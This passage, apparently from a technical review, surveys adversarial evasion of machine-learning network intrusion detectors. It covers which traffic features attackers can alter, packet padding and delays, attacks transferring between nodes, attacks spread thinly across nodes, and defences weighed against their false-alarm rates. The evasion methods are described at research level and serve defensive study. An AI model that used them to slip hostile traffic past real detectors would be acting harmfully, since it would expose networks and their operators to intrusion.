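A zero on any component makes the whole score zero. A feature with one component at 0.5 and the rest at 1 scores $0.5^{1/5} = 0.87$, the lowest score that elShehaby and Matrawy count as highly alterable. By this measure, attackers can easily alter 18 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15, while 25 are practically fixed. In the corrected CIC-IDS2018, 31 of the 88 features are easy to alter and 38 are practically fixed. The components and cut-offs are matters of judgement, and the two researchers expect operators to adjust them.

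### Why published success rates can mislead

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, ran seven attack methods on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. They then checked whether the altered records obeyed basic rules, such as each connection having exactly one protocol. With some methods, up to 80.3% of the records were invalid. Discarding these records cut the measured severity of most attacks by 52% to nearly 100%.

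*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* suggests that evasion is not mostly an artefact of careless experiments. The study altered only the 42 of its 82 features that an attacker can at least partly control. Even so, 74% to 93% of the altered flows were inconsistent, for example because bytes per second no longer equalled bytes divided by duration. The study then repeated the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. Under the largest changes, a small convolutional network detected 20.7% of attacks, compared with 18.7% without the recalculation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

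The two results probably differ because Grini and colleagues discarded invalid records after the attack finished, while the other study's attack could search for valid ones while it ran. A large share of invalid records therefore makes a success rate unreliable, but doesn't prove that the true rate is low. Even the recalculated flows may not match any sequence of packets a computer could send.

Neural networks' detection rates depended heavily on how much an attacker was allowed to change the traffic's features. The table shows detection rates on corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The smaller limit lets an attacker roughly double the value of a typical feature, and the larger one lets the attacker multiply it by five. The last column shows the detection rate for unaltered attacks from a family missing from the training data, averaged over six such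 families.

| Classifier | Worst result, smaller changes | Worst result, larger changes | Unaltered attacks of an unfamiliar type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer network | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

An exact search confirmed that the trees resist the smaller changes, so the result does not depend on a weak attack. The trees may rely heavily on server replies and TCP flags, which the simulated attacker could not alter, but the study did not test this explanation. An attacker limited to the smaller changes would do better against any of these classifiers by switching to an unfamiliar kind of attack than by disguising a familiar one.

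Hakim and colleagues also tested evasion on their four small industrial models. They used HopSkipJump, a black-box method that needs only the classifier's decisions, on 100 samples per model. All four models started with an accuracy of 0.94 or 0.95. The feed-forward and recurrent networks fell to 0.06, while the decision tree and the convolutional network kept about half their accuracy.

The test altered feature values, not packets. The 16 inputs are yes-or-no values, and the team describes no step to keep them that way, so some altered samples may have values that no packet could produce. The team also states no limit on the size of the changes. An accuracy of 0.06 is far below the 0.5 that guessing would give on a balanced sample, and is what one would expect if the method reversed every prediction, including the six that were originally wrong. Because this was a single run, it is better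 evidence that the two networks are vulnerable to altered inputs than it is of the exact ranking of the four models.

Some researchers doubt that attackers use such methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients and that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients for evasion. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, though, because a successful evasion raises no alarm, so investigators have little reason to look for one.

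### Tests with packet sequences

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) alters packets to fool classifiers that recognise applications in encrypted traffic. Its example is a censor that uses a connection's first 30 packets to decide whether to block it. NetGuise can only pad and delay packets, within limits on bandwidth and delay, and it keeps their order, direction and number. An attempt succeeds if the censor's classifier misclassifies the traffic as one particular permitted application.

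NetGuise succeeded 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another when it had all 30 packets before selecting its changes. When it had to make each change before the next packet arrived, as on a live connection, success fell to 33.2% and 5.6%, so most of the higher success rate depended on having later packets in advance. In a further test with all the packets available in advance, NetGuise still succeeded 43.5% of the time after both sides had retrained four times.

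These figures do not apply directly to intrusion detection. NetGuise assumes a cooperating machine at each end of the connection, whereas an intruder usually can't shape the victim's replies. However, an intruder's traffic only has to pass as normal, which is easier than imitating one chosen application.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) found that changes made to hide an attack may be lost when the traffic is converted into packets. They applied PANDA, an earlier method that changes only the gaps between packets, to scans and address spoofing against smart-home devices. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal traffic and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack. The changes clearly shifted the reconstruction error while the data were in memory,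 but the error returned almost to its original level after they saved the traffic as a packet capture and read it back. Part of the change was lost because capture files round times to whole microseconds and each timestamp must be later than the last.

### Whether one disguise works at every node

If every node runs the same classifier on the same features, a flow that gets past one node gets past all of them. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much separate training helps. They simulated 40 participants, each of which altered examples to fool its own model and then tried them on the other participants' models. The table shows accuracy on photographs and on news articles.

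| Training | Photographs | Altered photographs | News | Altered news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Local only | 38% | 33% | 79% | 23% |
| Personalised | 76% | 13% | 76% | 26% |

Personalised training shares information between participants but gives each one a somewhat different model. On photographs, it was much more accurate than local training but lost most of that accuracy when another participant attacked. The percentages would differ for network traffic, but the zeros would probably recur, because they result from all participants having the same model.

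On photographs, an outsider with no copy of the model reduced accuracy almost as much, using a separately trained substitute to cut the accuracy of federated averaging to 2%. On news, accuracy fell only to 25%.

Separately trained models can have similar boundaries. Suppose a second node has an SVM with $w = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $b = -1$. The altered flow at (1.4, 0.2), which sits on the first node's boundary, scores 0.24 at the second node and raises an alarm. But shifting the original flow by 1.2 instead of 1.0 can move it to (1.04, 0.28), where it scores −0.15 at the first node and zero at the second. An attacker who knows both models therefore needs a change only 20% larger to reach the point where neither raises an alarm.

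Experiments on network data also suggest that changing the type of classifier gives limited protection. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020) describes a case in which 90% of previously altered traffic still passes after an operator replaces a detector with one of a different design. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) tested every pairing of four attacker models with four defender models. On average, defenders detected 53% of altered attacks when both sides used the same type of model and 55% when they used different types.

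Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, found larger differences between models. Alatawi used eight methods to alter attacks so that they would fool one neural network, then tested them on 14 other classifiers. The published detection rates imply that about 82% of the altered attacks evaded the original neural network, 71% evaded a random forest and 25% evaded LightGBM. The random forest and LightGBM had each detected at least 97% of the unaltered attacks, so an operator could not have predicted the random forest's weakness from that result.

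This forest did much worse than the one in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, probably in part because Alatawi's attacks could change features that a real attacker can't. The datasets and thresholds also differ.

Combining such models by majority vote did not help on average. The vote let through 60% of the altered attacks, compared with an average of 56% for the individual models. (The paper also gives that average as 41%, but its detection rates match 56%.) The success rate of PGD attacks against voting groups reached 98%. As with ordinary correlated errors, voting fails because the models make the same mistakes, but here the attacker looks for those mistakes.

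Using different features at each node looks more promising. *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (2022) found that mismatched network structures stopped attacks from transferring between models only in certain cases, while randomising the features reduced transfer significantly. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) also argues that transfer is less likely when models rely on different features or training data.

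Differences in training data can greatly affect how well a classifier detects unfamiliar attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained its random forest five times without port scans, using different samples and random starting values each time. The forest detected 81% to 85% of port scans in two runs and only 23% to 26% in the other three. If several nodes used forests trained separately in this way, one might therefore catch a scan that another misses, but an operator could not predict which one would.

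Giving nodes different features is mainly an option for systems that combine verdicts, since nodes that average their models need matching features.

### Spreading an attack across nodes

An attacker can also leave each flow unaltered but spread the activity so thinly that no node sees enough to notice. *A Survey on Enterprise Network Security* (2023) describes attackers who split an attack into small parts and assign each to a different hijacked machine. *immUNITY* (2026) notes that scans and password guessing produce only a few packets per flow, so a detector may need to keep records across flows to recognise them.

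A small node may collect very little evidence. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) compares sensors that record traffic sent to unused addresses. If a scanner sends 100,000 packets per second to random addresses across the internet, a sensor with more than 10 million addresses should receive about 226,430 packets in 15 minutes, while one with 336 addresses should receive about seven.

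Pooling counts across nodes can reveal an attack that is too small to detect at any one of them. Suppose 20 nodes each independently record an average of 25 failed logins an hour, with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker adds five wrong guesses an hour at each node, an increase of only one standard deviation, which would not look unusual. Across all the nodes, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is $5\sqrt{20} \approx 22.4$, so the extra 100 guesses put the total 4.5 standard deviations above average. With $N$ nodes, pooling makes evenly spread activity stand out $\sqrt{N}$ times as much.

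This works only if the nodes send their counts. If they send only verdicts, the fusion centre receives 20 reports of normal traffic, and no voting rule can detect the attack. The calculation also assumes that the counts vary independently. A fault in a shared login system could raise them at every node at once and cause a false alarm.

In *SweepSketch*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2026) tested pooling on carpet bombing, a flood that spreads traffic across a block of addresses so that each machine stays below its alarm threshold. Methods that looked for unusual sources reached an F1 of at most 0.049, partly because attackers can fake source addresses. SweepSketch instead counts how many addresses in each destination block receive traffic. Its F1 was 0.991 on a collection that included 71 real attack captures, and it raised an alarm before the end of 95.6% of simulated half-second attacks.

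Some harmless services also spread their traffic evenly over a block of addresses, so SweepSketch compares each block's traffic with its own recent traffic. During a long attack, this baseline rises to the attack's level within about 22 to 30 seconds, after which the detector stops treating the traffic as new. When Yan and colleagues grouped alarms into episodes, 89% of the alarms were correct, which is less impressive than the F1 score.

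Spreading an attack can therefore hide it from nodes that work alone, but it is much less effective against nodes that pool the right counts. The designer must still choose in advance what to count. For example, totals for each destination would not reveal an attacker who tries one password on each of many unrelated networks.

### Defences and their false alarms

Adversarial training adds altered attacks to the training data, so that the classifier learns to flag them too. For a linear SVM, the effect is easy to calculate. If an attacker can move a hostile flow by a distance $r$, its score can fall by $r\lVert w \rVert$, and its worst-case hinge loss becomes

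$$\max(0,\ 1 - f(x) + r\lVert w \rVert)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the flow at (2, 1) has a loss of 0.5 instead of zero. Raising the constant $b$ from −1 to −0.5 removes this loss, but it also raises the score of a harmless flow at (0.5, 0.5) from −0.3 to 0.2, which causes a false alarm. A defence that detects more altered attacks may do so only by lowering the alarm threshold, so a fair comparison keeps the false-alarm rate fixed.

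Alatawi found that adversarial training cut the success rate of PGD attacks to 5% and FGSM attacks to 3%, but two of the other attack methods still succeeded about 40% of the time. The best defense was an ensemble of adversarially trained LightGBM models, which reduced the average attack success rate to 3%. It stopped seven of the eight methods completely, but the eighth succeeded 27% of the time.

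These results may not hold for new methods of altering records. A second classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight methods had produced an altered record, so each method leaves recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to detect those traces, which a different method or a realistic change to packets might not leave.

The ensemble's false-alarm rate is also unclear. Its balanced accuracy of 0.98 is an average over normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks, so the ensemble could wrongly flag up to about 6% of normal traffic. If the false-alarm rate is 2% and one flow in 10,000 is hostile, at best about 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

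Another defence passes every flow labelled normal to a second detector. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combines several adversarially trained classifiers with an autoencoder that rechecks the flows they label normal. The combined system detected 88% of attacks altered by another neural network on NSL-KDD and 91% on UNSW-NB15. A second check can only add alarms, including false ones. If the first stage wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless flows and the second flags 1% of the rest, the total is about 1.1%. With a detection rate of 95% and one hostile flow in 10,000, precision falls from 8.7% to 0.9%.

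Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two detectors for altered packet timing. The first caught 99.7% of altered windows (short sequences of packets) and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 others, but it caught only 28% of altered port scans on one smart bulb. The second caught 98.6% of altered windows and wrongly flagged 1 of 1,342 others. Neither was tested on traffic that an attacker could both send and get past the autoencoder. The first was tested on alterations that existed only in memory, and the second on saved captures whose alterations had mostly stopped fooling the autoencoder. The team also assumed that the attacker didn't know about either detector.

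Extra detectors don't reduce the false alarms that the autoencoder already raises. Its threshold was set to flag 5% of the normal training traffic, which would mean far too many false alarms on a busy network.

Removing easily altered features leaves attackers fewer ways to disguise their traffic, whichever method they use. elShehaby and Matrawy either train without those features or replace their values with a neutral one, such as the average. They report that their detectors remained accurate and became much less vulnerable. Wu and colleagues also found that restricting such features, or observing more of each connection, substantially reduced evasion.

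The features that remain may be poor evidence of an attack when the detector is used on another network. elShehaby and Matrawy keep the region of the destination address and the application indicated by the destination port, both of which depend heavily on where the detector is. Hakim and colleagues' decision tree, which relied mainly on port categories, was one of the two models that best resisted evasion but did worst on the Gotham network.
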